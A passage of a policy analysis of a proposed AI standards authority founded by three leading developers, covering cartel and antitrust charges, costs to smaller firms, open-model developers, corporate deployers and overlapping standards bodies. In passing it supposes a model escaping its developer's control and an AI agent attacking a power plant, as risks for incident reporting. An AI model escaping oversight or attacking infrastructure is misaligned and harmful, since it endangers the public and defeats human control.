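Zuckerberg's approach would also leave the public with no way to compare companies' promises, because two developers could each say they had tested a model thoroughly and mean very different things. A company can accept full responsibility for its models and still report the results of a common test.

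### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a post of 13 September, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write the rules, who could take part and whom the rules would protect.

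Cohere competes with the three companies, so Gomez has an interest in the argument. Cohere later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call, which also promises common technical standards, so he does not object to common standards as such. Governments and non-profit organisations had also signed the call, whereas SAFA's founders are three companies.

A cartel is normally a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. SAFA's planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors does none of these things. But the slowdown in Hassabis's proposal would count as limiting output if the three companies agreed among themselves to delay their next models, however good their reasons.

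A government supervisor could reduce this legal risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Three companies acting alone could not rely on that argument. The founders would be safer if they gave the authority no power over slowdowns until Congress had authorised one.

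The authority could also hurt competitors without any illegal agreement. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million per model. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 5% for one with $100 million. Axios makes the same point about lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest developers already have.

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers part of this objection. But he also expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige". A bank that needed only a simple tool might still prefer a certified frontier developer over Cohere, and Cohere would lose business because of a safety scheme that didn't apply to it.

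These problems have ordinary remedies. The authority could publish its admission criteria, base fees on revenue, give smaller developers seats and let an outside panel hear appeals. Gomez's accusation will look stronger if the founders set up the authority without any of these measures.

### Developers of open models

Hassabis promised places on the board to developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The companies' plan seems to give these developers less, since Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be covered in the first round of evaluations. The authority could apply its standards to them later if their models reached the threshold, and they might then have to meet tests they had no part in writing.

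The same test can also affect open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model can add filters that block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix flaws after release. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. If evaluators take this into account, an open model will fail more often than a closed one with the same abilities.

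This difference is partly justified, because the risk is different. But an open model can help defenders and outside researchers, and companies that sell access to closed models may be too quick to dismiss those benefits. Open-model developers should therefore have a say in the tests, though that is not a reason to exempt them.

An American voluntary body would also have little power over Chinese open models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the administration was considering a ban on these models, which Nvidia and other technology companies opposed. Hassabis's rules would eventually apply to models from any country, but only the government can keep a foreign model out of the American market. Even a ban would be hard to enforce against copies that people had already downloaded.

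### The companies that use AI

Large customers have also started asking for influence. Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, reports that FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November. They say the policy discussion has left out businesses that use AI. Their campaign targets Washington rather than SAFA, but their complaints concern the authority's planned tasks.

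John Bailey, an adviser to the council, points out that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the models. A hospital or an airline might learn from the news that a model it relies on has escaped its developer's control. The council also worries that suddenly shutting down a model could create new dangers if a company has built it into a critical system.

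The authority's incident rules could address both concerns, for example by requiring a developer to warn affected customers and give them a way to switch to another model. People who build and test models might not think of this, which is a good reason to give customers seats.

But customers can't stand in for the public. They want reliable models and early warnings, but also low prices and few restrictions. People who neither build nor buy AI, such as the neighbours of a power plant that an AI agent attacks, would still need someone to represent them. On the Lawfare podcast, Nguyen argued more broadly for more voices from outside the laboratories and governments (Lawfare).

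Customers can also set requirements for AI suppliers through their contracts. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that the largest users of AI should agree on minimum requirements, within the limits of antitrust law. Suppliers would have to provide independent test results, give access to evidence after an incident and correct failures. The big timber retailers used their purchasing power in a similar way. Pressure from customers could make developers such as Meta and xAI follow a standard they had declined to join, if they wanted the business.

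### One standard or one more

The authority would join many other organizations and governments working on AI standards and rules. The Frontier Model Forum already writes guidance on tests and safety frameworks, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sit on its board. INCITS is drafting a risk standard under ANSI's rules. California, New York and the EU have their own requirements for reporting incidents, and the White House accord has its own auditors. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyber attacks, according to Observer.

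On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly and publish safety frameworks, though the government has not yet set thresholds or penalties (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that followed SAFA's rules would still have to follow Australia's. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and propose reserving seats for them.

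SAFA's founders have no contracts through which to impose a standard on Meta, xAI or a Chinese laboratory, so they can't merge these rules as the payment card brands merged theirs. But they can merge their own rules. In autumn 2025 the three companies had very different thresholds for cyber capability. If the authority got them to use the same threshold and publish comparable results, it would have done something the Forum has not.

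The authority could also accredit auditors. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common qualification. If all six signatories used auditors approved by the authority, this would connect two schemes that are now separate. That is far from certain, because Meta would have to accept the judgement of a body whose creation Zuckerberg reportedly opposed.

The case for a new standard is weaker for incident reporting, because a fourth form with its own deadlines would only add work in an emergency. The authority would be more useful if it persuaded governments to accept one form, then limited its own rules to the near misses that the laws don't cover.

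According to 李, a person who has worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. This is easy to believe, because the Forum's own advisory board is unfinished and setting up a body costs its founders far less than delaying a profitable model.

The founders could still divide the work so that the two bodies did not compete. The Forum's specialists could draft tests and share confidential warnings, and a SAFA board with an outside majority could decide which tests became standards. FASB has a similar arrangement with its Emerging Issues Task Force. The division would depend on that outside majority, which the founders have not promised.
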